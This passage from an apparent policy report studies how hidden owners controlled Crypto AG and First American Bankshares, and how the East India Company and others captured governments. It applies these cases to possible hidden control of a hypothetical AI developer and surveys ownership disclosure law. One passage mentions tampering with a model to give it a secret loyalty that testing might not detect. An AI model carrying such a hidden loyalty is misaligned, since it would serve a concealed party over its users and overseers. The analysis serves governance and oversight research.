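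The CIA left most of the concealment to the BND. A law firm in Liechtenstein set up shell companies and used bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so the registration documents did not have to name the owners. According to the BND's internal history, the BND paid the law firm every year, mostly for its silence. The BND also kept the accounts and handed over the CIA's share of the profits in cash, in an underground car park. The new owners appointed a new board, and only one of its members knew of the CIA's involvement.

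Crypto made at least two versions of its products. Friendly governments got secure machines, and the rest got machines whose output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to break the code. Some executives and a few people at partner companies knew, but hundreds of employees built, sold and repaired the machines without knowing. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and at times in the 1980s its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China never bought any because they were suspicious of the company's links to the West.

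The first serious warning came in 1977, seven years after the sale, when Crypto's former head of research and development correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), describes his warning.

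The police asked the army's signals office for help, and the office proposed obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. Finding one took until 1982. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits didn't match the description in the user manual. It then concentrated on the security of Switzerland's own machines and had no staff left for the police's question.

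Part of the story soon became public. The National Security Archive (2020) recounts how the author James Bamford found Friedman's correspondence with Hagelin while researching a book that came out in 1982. The US government classified the papers again, saying an archive had released them by mistake. The papers showed that Hagelin had worked closely with American intelligence in the 1950s, but they couldn't show who had owned his company since 1970.

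Iran became suspicious in 1986, when President Reagan described Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin in enough detail to make it plain that the Americans had decoded them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and Iran used them too. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Bühler did not know that the equipment he sold was rigged. After he came home, Crypto dismissed him and the Swiss press took up his case.

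The police investigated again in 1994, questioning Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any tampering, and the others had just heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with some West German capital behind it, but reported in May 1995 that they could not identify the real owners. Two years later they gave Crypto, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive results.

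Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto, yet it told the police that it had no indication of this. The service was learning to break the weak encryption in Crypto's machines itself and didn't want to disturb its relations with the Americans. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the service had no authority to put those interests ahead of a police inquiry, and that politicians should have made the choice.

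Inside the service, only the chief and one or two others knew at any time. In 2017 the head of its successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. The defence minister first heard about Crypto in August 2019, and the full Swiss government in November, when journalists were already investigating. It is still unclear whether an earlier defence minister knew. Crypto's managers believed that a member of parliament on their board had told him in 1994, but the board member denied having known who owned the company, and the former minister said he did not remember learning it.

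In February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, the Post and two European broadcasters, ZDF and SRF, revealed the ownership using a leaked 96-page CIA history and a German account. The Germans had left in the early 1990s, and nobody had publicly proved the CIA's control before the agency sold off the company's assets in 2018.

### First American Bankshares

BCCI, the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, wanted to own banks in the United States, but American regulators distrusted it. It was registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, managed from London and audited by two firms, so no single authority could examine the whole bank. *BCCI in the United States*, a chapter of the 1992 report by US Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes BCCI's first attempt to buy a New York bank through a nominee. The nominee earned about $34,000 a year, and $3 million of his $4.5 million in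 assets was a loan from his sister. New York's banking regulator, John Heimann, blocked that purchase and then another.

BCCI made its next purchase in the names of much richer people. Between December 1977 and February 1978, it bought almost 20% of Financial General Bankshares, a Washington banking group, through four clients from the Middle East. Each client held slightly less than 5%, the level above which American law requires disclosure. The Federal Reserve (1991) quoted a telex in which a BCCI officer warned, during the purchases, that BCCI's name must not appear as the source of most of the investors' money.

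Financial General's managers sued, and in April 1978 a federal judge found that BCCI and the four clients had agreed to pool their votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, settled its own case on mild terms that let the investors continue if they offered to buy out the other shareholders. The investors formed a holding company, CCAH, and in November 1980 asked the Federal Reserve for permission to take over the whole group.

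The Federal Reserve knew what it needed to find out, and asked repeatedly. The answers were the problem:

| What the Federal Reserve wanted to know | What it received | Why this didn't settle the matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was BCCI behind the purchase? | Written and spoken denials from the investors and their lawyers | BCCI kept its agreements with the nominees outside the United States, some of them in its top executives' private offices |
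| Whose money was it? | A statement that all the investors would use personal funds | BCCI had made the loans through its foreign offices and affiliates |
| Were the investors rich enough? | For the largest, a Saudi accountant's certificate of $134 million, given "without any responsibility"; for some others, a letter saying that a ruler's wealth was inseparable from his state's | A rich man can still be a nominee |
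| Did other agencies object to the investors? | No objections from the CIA or the State Department | The Federal Reserve asked about the investors but not about BCCI |

At a hearing in April 1981, the Federal Reserve's lawyer, Robert Mannion, asked how two investors who said they had acted separately had both ended up buying the same bank with BCCI's advice. Kamal Adham, the largest investor, replied that such coincidences happened in his part of the world. He assured the hearing that none of the investors would be a cover for anyone else. Virginia's chief bank regulator, Sidney Bailey, urged the Federal Reserve to reject the purchase. He couldn't see why ordinary investors would pay so far above the market price, and he thought regulators would struggle to tell who really controlled the bank.

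The Federal Reserve approved the purchase in August 1981. The takeover was complete by April 1982, and the group became First American Bankshares.

According to charges the Federal Reserve brought ten years later, under BCCI's usual agreement with a nominee, BCCI lent him the money for the shares and promised never to make him repay it himself. The nominee signed a transfer deed with the buyer's name left blank. BCCI could vote the shares, sell them and keep any profit, and it covered any losses and paid the nominee a fee. Adham, for example, borrowed $13.1 million from BCCI for the cash part of his original investment. In December 1982 BCCI bought 15,050 of his shares for $27.1 million and left them registered to him. The Federal Reserve calculated that BCCI controlled at least 25% of CCAH at the time of the takeover and about 60% by 1991.

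### Why the Federal Reserve's checks failed

The assurances were almost no use as evidence because an honest investor and a nominee would both have given them. If an official thought there was a 30% chance that BCCI was the real buyer, and was sure to hear a denial either way, the denial should not have changed that estimate. Records of where the money came from would have been much better evidence because a nominee's records would have looked different from an honest investor's. The denials became useful later because they were false statements to a regulator, and the Federal Reserve could charge people over them.

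*The Regulators*, another chapter of the Senate report, finds that Federal Reserve officials were persistent and could hardly have proved the nominee agreements by examining this one purchase. It also argues that the investors' stories were so implausible that the Federal Reserve could have refused permission on that ground alone. Both judgments can be right, because the Federal Reserve had enough evidence to reject an application that depended on BCCI not being the buyer, even though it had too little to prove that BCCI was.

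Its inquiry was also too narrow. BCCI wasn't formally part of the application, so officials didn't study how it had tried to enter other markets. By then Heimann ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. His staff had evidence that BCCI used nominees elsewhere, but they failed to pass it on.

The investors' lawyers made it harder for the Federal Reserve to reject the application. Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary with an excellent reputation, told the hearing that BCCI had no role in the purchase. One of his colleagues on the case had been a lawyer at the Federal Reserve, so officials there would have had to disbelieve a former colleague's clients to reject the application.

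Clifford became chairman of First American, and his law partner, Robert Altman, became its president. Both denied knowing that BCCI owned it. American Banker's *BCCI role in US bank detailed* describes a congressional staff report that concluded they should have known. Prosecutors charged both men in 1992. A New York jury acquitted Altman the following year, and Clifford, who was in poor health, never stood trial. Taylor's *From Statesman to Front Man* quotes one of the prosecutors, who believed that Clifford didn't think he was guilty of anything. A hidden owner may prefer a chairman who believes the official shareholders are the real owners, because he can defend them without lying.

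### How the secret survived, and how it ended

BCCI used its control most openly in New York. *BCCI in the United States, Part Two* reports that BCCI officers chose First American's offices there, negotiated for its new branches and supplied two of its senior staff. At a 1985 meeting of BCCI's American managers, one of these two said that "we" had $7 billion of assets in America. The figure made sense only if he was counting First American and another bank that BCCI secretly owned. BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, kept Clifford and Altman apart from his own staff by meeting the two men first and briefing the staff after they had left.

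Bank examiners noticed nothing wrong at First American. Even after the hidden ownership came out, regulators found only limited evidence that the bank had given BCCI or its customers special treatment. BCCI seems to have kept the bank largely for future use. An auditor who looks for suspicious decisions will find little if a hidden owner has not yet used its control.

Several agencies had better information than the examiners, but it reached the Federal Reserve late or not at all:

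- In 1985 and 1986, the CIA told the Treasury Department about the ownership, and the Treasury didn't tell the Federal Reserve.
- In September 1988, a BCCI officer described the arrangement to an undercover customs agent, who was recording him. The Federal Reserve obtained the tape only in December 1990, about six months after prosecutors had played it at a public trial.
- In February 1989, two tax investigators briefed a Federal Reserve official on their evidence. A week later the Federal Reserve concluded that there was nothing irregular, and it soon let First American buy another bank.
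- In the spring of 1990, the Bank of England knew that BCCI had lent large sums against CCAH's shares. It kept the details from the Federal Reserve because it was trying to prevent BCCI's collapse.

When the Federal Reserve asked directly about such loans, at the end of 1989, BCCI replied that the information was confidential.

The proof came from a prosecutor who was investigating BCCI's other crimes. In November 1990 the Manhattan district attorney's office told the Federal Reserve that a report by BCCI's auditors described large loans secured by CCAH shares. A Federal Reserve examiner read the report in London on December 10, almost nine years after the takeover and 13 years after BCCI began buying the shares. Authorities in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991, and the Federal Reserve imposed a $200 million penalty.

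### Suspicion was common and proof was rare

Neither secret was a complete surprise when it came out. MEES's *Federal Reserve to Investigate BCCI-FAB Link* (1991), a trade newsletter's report on the new inquiry, mentions "many years of speculation and suspicion" about First American's ownership. The Swiss police had a correct account of Crypto from a former senior employee in 1977. But investigators lacked documents connecting the hidden owners to the shares, and the owners had put those documents in countries where the investigators couldn't demand them.

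The investigators also assumed that anyone in government who knew the answer would tell them. But Swiss intelligence kept quiet because the rigged machines were useful to it, and the Bank of England kept quiet because it feared a bank collapse. Officials who discovered that Keel secretly owns 60 of Fernhill's votes might stay silent for similar reasons. An intelligence agency might want to keep reading what Fernhill's customers type, or a finance ministry might worry that a scandal would bring down the stock market.

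Crypto's secret lasted more than five times as long as First American's, probably more because of who the owners were than how they hid their ownership. The CIA and the BND could classify documents and prosecute leakers, and Crypto was profitable. BCCI was losing money and laundering drug traffickers' profits, so auditors and prosecutors were already reading its files for other reasons. If BCCI had been solvent and otherwise honest, its ownership of First American might have stayed secret much longer.

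### How an AI developer would differ

The biggest difference is the price. The $5.75 million from 1970 is worth about $50 million today, which an intelligence agency can spend without anyone noticing. Investors value the leading AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so secretly buying even a tenth of one would mean hiding payments of tens of billions. A hidden controller would probably choose something cheaper, such as recruiting an executive or tampering with the model. American intelligence used similar methods at Crypto first, paying the founder and helping to design the product years before it bought the shares.

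AI developers also get far more scrutiny. Few people outside the cipher business had heard of Crypto, whereas journalists, regulators and investors follow every large AI company. But they mostly look at what the models can do and how safe they are. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, covered the speed of its research, not whose instructions its directors follow. First American's bank examiners were also checking for things other than who controlled the bank.

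Staff turnover should help expose hidden control. Crypto had about 250 employees in the mid-1970s, while the largest AI developers have thousands, and many of them move to competitors or start their own companies. People who leave can talk more freely, and the 1977 warning came from someone who had left. But most of Crypto's employees had nothing to reveal. At an AI developer, turnover is more likely to expose tampering with a model, which engineers might notice, than an agreement between Keel and three fund managers whom the engineers have never met.

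A developer's rivals have a strong motive to expose a hidden owner, and they employ people who can test its models. Crypto had rivals too, but its secret owners spread damaging stories about them and bribed officials who bought cipher machines. A competitor's accusation is easy to dismiss as self-interested. Testing might not settle the question either. Swiss engineers examined a suspect Crypto machine and couldn't decide whether someone had rigged it, and an AI model with a secret loyalty would be much more complicated.

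On balance, buying a leading AI developer in secret would be harder than buying Crypto or First American was. The added difficulty is much smaller for someone who controls the developer without owning shares, because there may be no large payments for outsiders to find.

### The cases nobody has exposed

Historians can study hidden owners only after someone has exposed them, and the exposed ones are probably not typical. In a hypothetical group of 100 secretly owned companies, 50 have careless owners, who each run a 10% risk of exposure every year, and 50 have careful owners, who each run a 1% risk. After 20 years, about 44 of the careless owners and 9 of the careful ones would have been exposed. A historian who studied those 53 cases would find that 83% of the owners were careless, although the true share is 50%. The historian could not study the 41 careful owners who were still hidden,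 even though they would be the most informative cases.

Both cases nearly stayed hidden. *The Regulators* concludes that the Federal Reserve might never have learned about the loans without the Manhattan district attorney. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation calls it a stroke of luck that the Swiss intelligence files on Crypto survived, because the services had destroyed many other records. The public learned of the CIA's role because someone leaked a history that the agency had written for itself, and without that history Crypto's owners might still be unknown.

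The record also leaves out schemes that failed early. BCCI's two rejected attempts in New York are known mainly because a later scheme succeeded and became a scandal. Regulators must have turned away other nominees whom nobody has written about. Hiding ownership would look harder if we could count those failures and easier if we could count the successes that were never discovered, but we can't tell from two famous cases which group is larger.

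The people who suspected that Crypto and First American had secret owners were right, but we can't say how often such suspicions are right. Nobody keeps a list of companies that were rumoured to have secret owners but didn't.

The same bias affects research on accounting frauds such as Wirecard's. It also affects mathematical models of how quickly secrets leak, because researchers have to fit them to secrets that did leak. The two cases show that an owner can stay hidden through lawsuits, police inquiries and direct questions from a regulator, but they can't show how many hidden owners there are. Careful owners probably stay hidden for longer than the average in known cases.

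## Companies that gained power over governments

The English East India Company came to rule tens of millions of people even though it had no hidden owner, and the British government took more than ninety years to remove it completely.

### How the Company kept its monopoly

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on December 31, 1600, giving it a monopoly over English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) describes a bargain in which the Company earned monopoly profits, while the Crown got customs duties, a share of captured ships and defence against other Europeans in Asia. But the Crown could cancel the charter with two years' notice, and the early Stuart kings kept licensing competitors.

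The Company's payments to politicians therefore began partly as protection money. *Securing the East India Monopoly* (Bogart, 2014) lists them. In 1641 Charles I forced the Company to lend him £63,283 worth of pepper, and about half the money was never repaid. Forty years later a group of dissident shareholders asked Charles II to charter a rival. The Company's governor, Josiah Child, gave the king 10,000 guineas, and the king turned the rival down. A similar gift followed every New Year's Day until 1688.

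Parliament became more powerful after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the Company paid MPs too. In 1695 a House of Commons inquiry heard that the Company had spent more than £200,000 trying to win over the king and MPs. But the Company got surprisingly little for its money. When William III needed to pay for a war in 1697, it offered to lend him £500,000 at 4% interest, and a rival syndicate won the monopoly by offering £2 million at 8%. The syndicate's loan gave the government four times as much cash, though it would cost eight times as much a year in interest.

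The old Company recovered by getting several of its own people into the Commons and merging with its rival, a merger completed in 1709. By then the government owed the merged Company £3.2 million, and Parliament couldn't cancel its privileges without first repaying the debt. The tax office has a similar problem with Fernhill's software, because leaving costs more than staying. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool proposed to take over the debt at a lower interest rate and let others trade with India for a fee. The Commons rejected the proposal by 223 votes to 138, and the Company gave the king £200,000. In 1744 it lent another £1 million and got its monopoly extended until at least 1783.

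For most of the seventeenth century, the state had more power than the Company, although the Company's payments to keep out competitors fit Stigler's theory well. Rivals got official permission to trade in about 9% of the years from 1600 to 1701, and in none from 1702 to 1760. Bogart attributes the change mainly to stable politics, stronger legal protection under acts of Parliament, and a government that could raise money elsewhere and had less reason to demand it from the Company.

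### An army, a province and an uninformed Parliament

The Company also had its own army. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) describes how its troops, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in June 1757. In 1764 they beat a wider alliance at Buxar, and in 1765 Clive obtained control of Bengal's treasury for the Company. The Company could then pay its soldiers with taxes from the people they had conquered. By the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 troops, most of them Indian.

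British ministers first took an interest in the East India Company's money. William Pitt the Elder preferred taxing the Company's Indian profits to taxing the American colonies, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019). His ally William Beckford wrote to him that "we must look to the East and not to the West". In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

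Popular histories often say that about a quarter of MPs owned Company stock in this period, and give this as the reason Parliament was so slow to act. The claim is plausible, since anyone could buy the stock, but it is hard to verify. A historian would have to match the names in the Company's ledgers against lists of MPs, and the total would count a small shareholder the same as a director. *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009) gives firmer numbers for a closer connection. Of the MPs elected to the 558-seat Commons in 1768, only nineteen had ever been to India, and seven of those were directors of the Company.

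Most of the other members of Parliament knew almost nothing about India, although plenty of printed material was available. Before 1772, few of them thought it was Parliament's job to make policy for India. Ignorance may explain the delay just as well as shareholding does, especially since Parliament limited the Company's dividends in 1767, which stockholders would not have wanted.

### The rescue, and how Parliament took control

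The Company's shares peaked in 1769. The next year, a famine in Bengal killed between one and ten million people, according to Robins. In 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. The Treasury relied on the Company's customs duties and annual payments, so ministers lent it £1.4 million. Because the Company needed the loan, it could not refuse conditions, and Parliament began to regulate it.

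| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1773 | Lent the money and passed rules for governing the Company's territory, under a new Governor-General | Its monopoly, army and Indian taxes |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on political matters | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1793 | Renewed the charter but let private merchants carry some goods | Most of its monopoly |
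| 1813 | Opened trade with India to others | The China trade and the government of India |
| 1833 | Ended the Company's commercial business | The government of India |
| 1858 | Replaced the Company with direct British rule | Little more than its name, until it dissolved in 1874 |

Parliament nearly went much further in 1783. A bill by Charles James Fox would have handed the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against it, and so did people who feared that Fox's friends would end up with all the valuable jobs in India. That fear was reasonable, because taking power from a company means giving it to someone else. George III let the House of Lords know he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy. The bill failed and the government fell.

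The 1784 law that replaced Fox's bill also made it harder to see who was in charge. Ministers could send secret orders about war and diplomacy through a committee of three directors, so the orders still appeared to outsiders to come from the Company. The committee had to pass them on without telling the other directors.

The monopoly outlived both laws because the Company had good political connections and was useful against the French. Bogart attributes its partial loss in 1813 to a combination of causes. Manufacturers in the north of England wanted access to the Indian market and had become too influential to ignore. Customs revenue from the India trade had fallen. The Company had also lost many of its connections to the governing party in the election that followed the assassination of the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, just before its charter came up for renewal. The Company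 kept its monopoly on the China trade, which still brought in a lot of revenue, for another twenty years.

Much of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, which led Parliament to take over the Company's rule in India the following year. Ministers had been able to direct the Company's main policies since 1784, so the takeover changed British politics less than it changed the law. Indians couldn't vote out either the Company or the British government that replaced it, which ruled until 1947.

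### What captor firms gained in the 1990s

The survey of formerly communist countries by Hellman and colleagues is better suited than one company's history to showing how common capture is and how much it harms everyone else. It covered managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, explains the method. For each of six institutions (parliament, the executive, the criminal courts, the civil courts, the central bank and the political parties), managers said whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected their business. A country's score is the share of firms that answered yes, averaged across the six.

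Firms are more willing to say that someone else's bribe hurt them than to admit paying one, so it was sensible to ask about the effects of bribery. A separate question identified "captor firms", which admitted making unofficial payments to influence the content of laws or rules.

Scores ranged from 6% in Uzbekistan to 41% in Azerbaijan. Russia and Ukraine both scored 32%, and Hungary and Slovenia both scored 7%. Uzbekistan's low score doesn't mean its government was clean, because firms in a dictatorship may have little chance to buy laws when the ruler writes them to suit himself.

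Captor firms did well only where capture was common. These are the average increases in sales over the previous three years, after inflation:

| | Captor firms | Other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-capture countries | 31% | 8% |
| Low-capture countries | 13% | 21% |

Some of the gap in the high-capture countries comes from differences between the firms, such as age and size. Allowing for these, Hellman and colleagues estimated a captor firm's advantage in sales growth, in percentage points, as roughly:

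advantage = 120 × S − 23

S is the country's capture score as a fraction. At Russia's score of 0.32, captor firms have an advantage of about 15 points. At Hungary's 0.07, they are about 15 points behind. Buying laws starts to benefit firms at a score of about 0.19. The estimated penalty in countries with little capture is only marginally significant, but the evidence that the advantage grows as capture spreads is stronger. If the advantage does grow this way, capture reinforces itself, because each firm that buys a law gives the next firm more reason to do the same.

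This harmed other firms, which grew more slowly and had less secure property rights. In high-capture countries, captor firms were more than five times as likely as others to report that their property rights had become safer, while the average firm's were less secure than in low-capture countries. Hellman and Kaufmann also found that high-capture countries had less private investment and more obstacles for small businesses trying to enter a market.

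The survey is limited because it relied on managers to report their own firms' growth. A firm that is already growing quickly also has more money for bribes, so growth could be partly a cause of the bribery. Captor firms expected most of their lead in growth to disappear, predicting sales growth of 30% over the next three years, against 27% for the others.

Captor firms tended to be newer private businesses with worse connections. Large, old, state-owned firms already knew the officials, so they seldom needed to pay them. In high-capture countries, 73% of captor firms complained of anti-competitive practices, compared with 51% of firms that were neither captors nor influential. Hellman and colleagues suggest that captor firms bought laws to break into markets that established firms had closed. The sample contained few very large private firms, so it provides little evidence about the richest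 oligarchs. But an AI developer that is losing to better-connected rivals might have as strong a motive to capture a government as the market leader has.

### Why early reform worked better

In *Intervention, corruption and capture*, Hellman and Schankerman (2000) argue that effective capture requires two conditions: firms can influence policy through private benefits to politicians, and this influence is concentrated in a few firms. If a hundred firms with opposing interests can all buy influence, their efforts may largely cancel out. Using the same survey, Hellman and Schankerman found that economic reform improved government in countries with little capture but not in countries with a lot of it. Selling a state company, for instance, doesn't create much competition if the buyer wrote the terms of the sale.

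Political competition seems to limit capture. Among countries that had reformed their economies equally far, those with stronger civil liberties had much less capture, and countries that changed their governments more often made more progress with reform. These are correlations, and capture can also weaken civil liberties, so they don't establish that more political competition would reduce capture.

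Russia's government freed itself from the oligarchs in a different way. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, quote Vladimir Putin telling business leaders in July 2000, shortly after he became president, "you have yourselves formed this very state". Within about three years, two of the most powerful oligarchs, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, had left the country, and a third, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was in jail. The state later took over the main part of Khodorkovsky's oil company. By then, neither businessmen nor anyone else could dictate to the Kremlin. Kaufmann distinguishes this capture by the state from the earlier capture of the state.

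### Measuring capture everywhere

Kaufmann's worldwide index, which covers 1996 to 2022, doesn't ask firms about bribes for laws. It averages a country's percentile ranks on three components:

- corruption and lack of independence in the legislature, courts, executive and media
- unequal access to politics and to public goods
- an "enabling environment", which combines standard governance scores with the shares of income and wealth that go to the richest 1% and 0.1%

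A country at the 20th percentile on two components and the 80th on the third gets a capture score of 40, where 100 is the worst. In 78 of the 172 countries, the capture score differs from an ordinary measure of corruption by at least ten percentile ranks. The United States and Chile look substantially worse on capture than on corruption.

That fits what many people suspect about lobbying and campaign money, but the index can't confirm it. Inequality is part of the index, so a very unequal country gets a worse score even if no one has shown that a company changed a law. Carpenter and Moss would not accept the score as proof of capture in any country. The index is more useful for following a country over time. In 61 countries, the score rose or fell by at least ten points between the first three years and the last three, so capture can develop or recede.

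### How California broke a railroad's power

The Southern Pacific Railroad and its predecessor owned most of California's railways from the 1870s, and many farmers had no other way to get their crops to market. In 1879 the state adopted a new constitution that created an elected three-member commission to control railway rates. The railroad soon won over a majority of the commissioners, which was easier than winning over a legislature.

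The railroad remained powerful for a quarter of a century after Californians learned a great deal about how it worked. In 1883 the widow of David Colton, one of its executives, sued his former partners, and newspapers printed hundreds of letters in which Collis Huntington, one of the railroad's owners, had discussed favours and money for politicians.

The Southern Pacific railroad influenced California's government mainly through party conventions. A few hundred delegates chose each party's candidates, and the railroad's political department, under the lawyer William Herrin, was good at managing delegates. In 1909 reformers in the legislature passed a law that let voters choose the candidates in primary elections. The next year Hiram Johnson won the Republican nomination for governor, and then the election, by promising to kick the Southern Pacific out of politics. In 1911 California gave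 its railroad commission much stronger powers, and voters approved the right to propose and reject laws and recall officials by popular vote.

The reform worked because the railroad now had to persuade several hundred thousand voters instead of a few hundred delegates. But the railroad may have been less powerful than Johnson claimed. Some later historians, including Richard Orsi, think its enemies exaggerated its power, and it certainly lost some important fights before 1910. Companies also learned to use the new system. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

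### How long it took, and who had the power afterwards

| Case | What ended the company's power | How long it took | Who gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East India Company | A cash crisis, rival manufacturers, charters that expired, and a mutiny | 19 years from control of Bengal's treasury to effective ministerial control, 48 to the loss of the India monopoly, 93 to direct rule | British ministers and merchants |
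| Russian oligarchs | A president who used prosecutors and police against them | Less than ten years from the mid-1990s | The president |
| Southern Pacific | Primary elections and a stronger commission | 32 years from the first commission | Voters, and later anyone who could pay for a ballot campaign |

The quickest remedy was also the worst. Only California moved power to a larger group of people without a war, a rebellion or arrests, and its voters had kept their rights throughout. People under the Company's rule in India had no such rights, and reform mostly followed the interests of people in Britain.

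### How far the comparison with AI holds

In some ways a present-day developer is much weaker than these companies were. Fernhill has no army or legal monopoly, and governments are far stronger now. A letter from London took around six months to reach Calcutta, so ministers often learned of a war they opposed only after the Company had started it. A modern government could cut off the electricity to Fernhill's data centres in an afternoon, if it was willing to do without Fernhill's software.

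Unlike Fernhill, the East India Company needed regular permission from the state. Its charter expired periodically, so its supporters had to win new votes in Parliament in 1793, 1813 and 1833. If Parliament had done nothing, the Company would have lost its privileges. An ordinary modern corporation carries on unless a legislature acts, so Fernhill's opponents would have to pass a law to limit its power, and Fernhill would only have to block that law. The licence that Vera wants could restore the older arrangement if it expired every few years and a legislature had to vote to renew it.

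All three kinds of company also depended on large numbers of people. The East India Company couldn't hold India without Indian soldiers, the oligarchs couldn't stop the police from obeying Putin, and the Southern Pacific couldn't prevent its customers from voting. Of these, AI would most weaken a company's dependence on soldiers. With automated soldiers and tax collectors, the East India Company would not have faced the rebellion of 1857, and its shareholders might have collected dividends from India for much longer.

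The largest difference may be how fast the technology changes. Parliament took nineteen years to gain effective control over the East India Company, whose technology hardly changed in that time. Ships were no faster in 1784 than in 1765, and a minister who had studied the Company in his youth still understood it in middle age. If developers are now improving their models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a legislature that takes nineteen years will be regulating a very different company from the one it studied. Licences would have to come up for renewal every two or three years, rather than every twenty.

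## What disclosure rules reveal

From January 1, 2027, the RAISE Act, New York's new law on advanced AI, will bar large developers from building, releasing or running their most powerful models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement has to name the developer's main owners, which neither California's AI law nor the EU's code of practice requires. The relevant section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires developers to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important in it changes. This makes it something close to a renewable licence, but legislators don't vote on renewals, so they can't use them to impose new conditions the way Parliament did with the East India Company's charter.

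Most other disclosure rules cover either a company's owners or its safety practices. Someone looking for Keel, who secretly directs the three funds that hold 60 of Fernhill's votes, would start with the rules on owners.

### Listed companies

If Fernhill listed its shares on an American stock exchange, anyone who acquired more than 5% of its voting shares would have to report it publicly to the Securities and Exchange Commission. For this purpose, an owner is anyone who can decide how to vote or sell the shares, even through an informal understanding. People who agree to act together count as one owner. Keel would therefore have to report all 60 votes, although none of the shares are in his name. If he illegally failed to report them, outsiders would see only separate filings from three funds with 20 votes each.

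BCCI's four clients each kept their stake in the target bank just below 5%, and only a lawsuit by the bank's managers established that they were acting together. Vera would have no reason to bring such a suit unless she already suspected Keel.

### The American register that dropped American companies

Private companies don't have to make these filings. Congress tried to make them disclose who owned or controlled them through the Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in 2021 over President Trump's veto. From January 2024, companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them. This requirement covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

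In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, and a final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent. The exemption left about 20,000 foreign companies that still have to report, or one in 1,600 of the companies originally covered. These companies have to name only their foreign owners, and a foreign investment fund doesn't have to name an American who controls it. FinCEN also plans to delete, all at once, what American companies and individuals have already filed.

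The Treasury's main reason for ending the requirement is cost. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent calls it a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and says that removing it won't compromise national security. The act lets the secretary exempt a class of companies if collecting their data would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to investigators. The argument has some merit, since most small companies have nothing to hide and a criminal can lie on the form.

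Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), they argue in their complaint that exempting more than 99.9% of the companies amounts to repealing the act. Erica Hanichak of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, says the rule "keeps the floodgates open" for money launderers who use American shell companies. The states also want to stop the deletion, which they say would break federal record-keeping rules and deprive investigators of evidence. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun the deletion, and that the exemption remains in effect while the case continues.

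*Shall Be Maintained*, a newsletter post by davidlopezkurtz, makes a narrower legal objection to the deletion. The act requires FinCEN to keep each reporting company's ownership data until at least five years after the company closes. The Treasury could reply that an exempt company is no longer a "reporting company", but that reading would let it delete almost everything Congress told it to keep.

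The claim about national security looks weak for a company like Fernhill. The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A foreign government could buy Fernhill's shares through a new Delaware company without having to report anything to FinCEN. The officials who screen foreign investments could still investigate, but they would first have to learn that the buyer was foreign.

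The old rule would still have revealed only limited information about an AI developer. Fernhill never had to report, because the act exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, more than $5 million in revenue and an office in the country. It also exempted many investment funds run by registered advisers. The rule would have covered small shell companies that Keel used to hold shares, and probably the Delaware companies that handled Leading the Future's payments. But only government users and, with a customer's consent, banks had access to the database, so a journalist or a Fernhill engineer could not have searched it.

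Banks still have to find out who owns a corporate customer, but Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes how FinCEN loosened this check too. Since February 2026, a bank has only had to check when the customer opens its first account, unless the bank has reason to doubt the earlier answer or its own risk procedures require another check. If Keel took over a shell company that already had a bank account, the bank might not find out for years.

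### Britain's public register

In Britain, anyone can look up a company's "people with significant control" online for free. Since 2016, most unlisted companies have had to name each person who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Large private companies are not exempt, so a British Fernhill would have to file.

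Keel would legally have to appear on the register, because British law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person behind the nominee. If he hid his stake, the register would show only Vera, with 40%. The three funds wouldn't appear, because each holds 20%, which is below the threshold.

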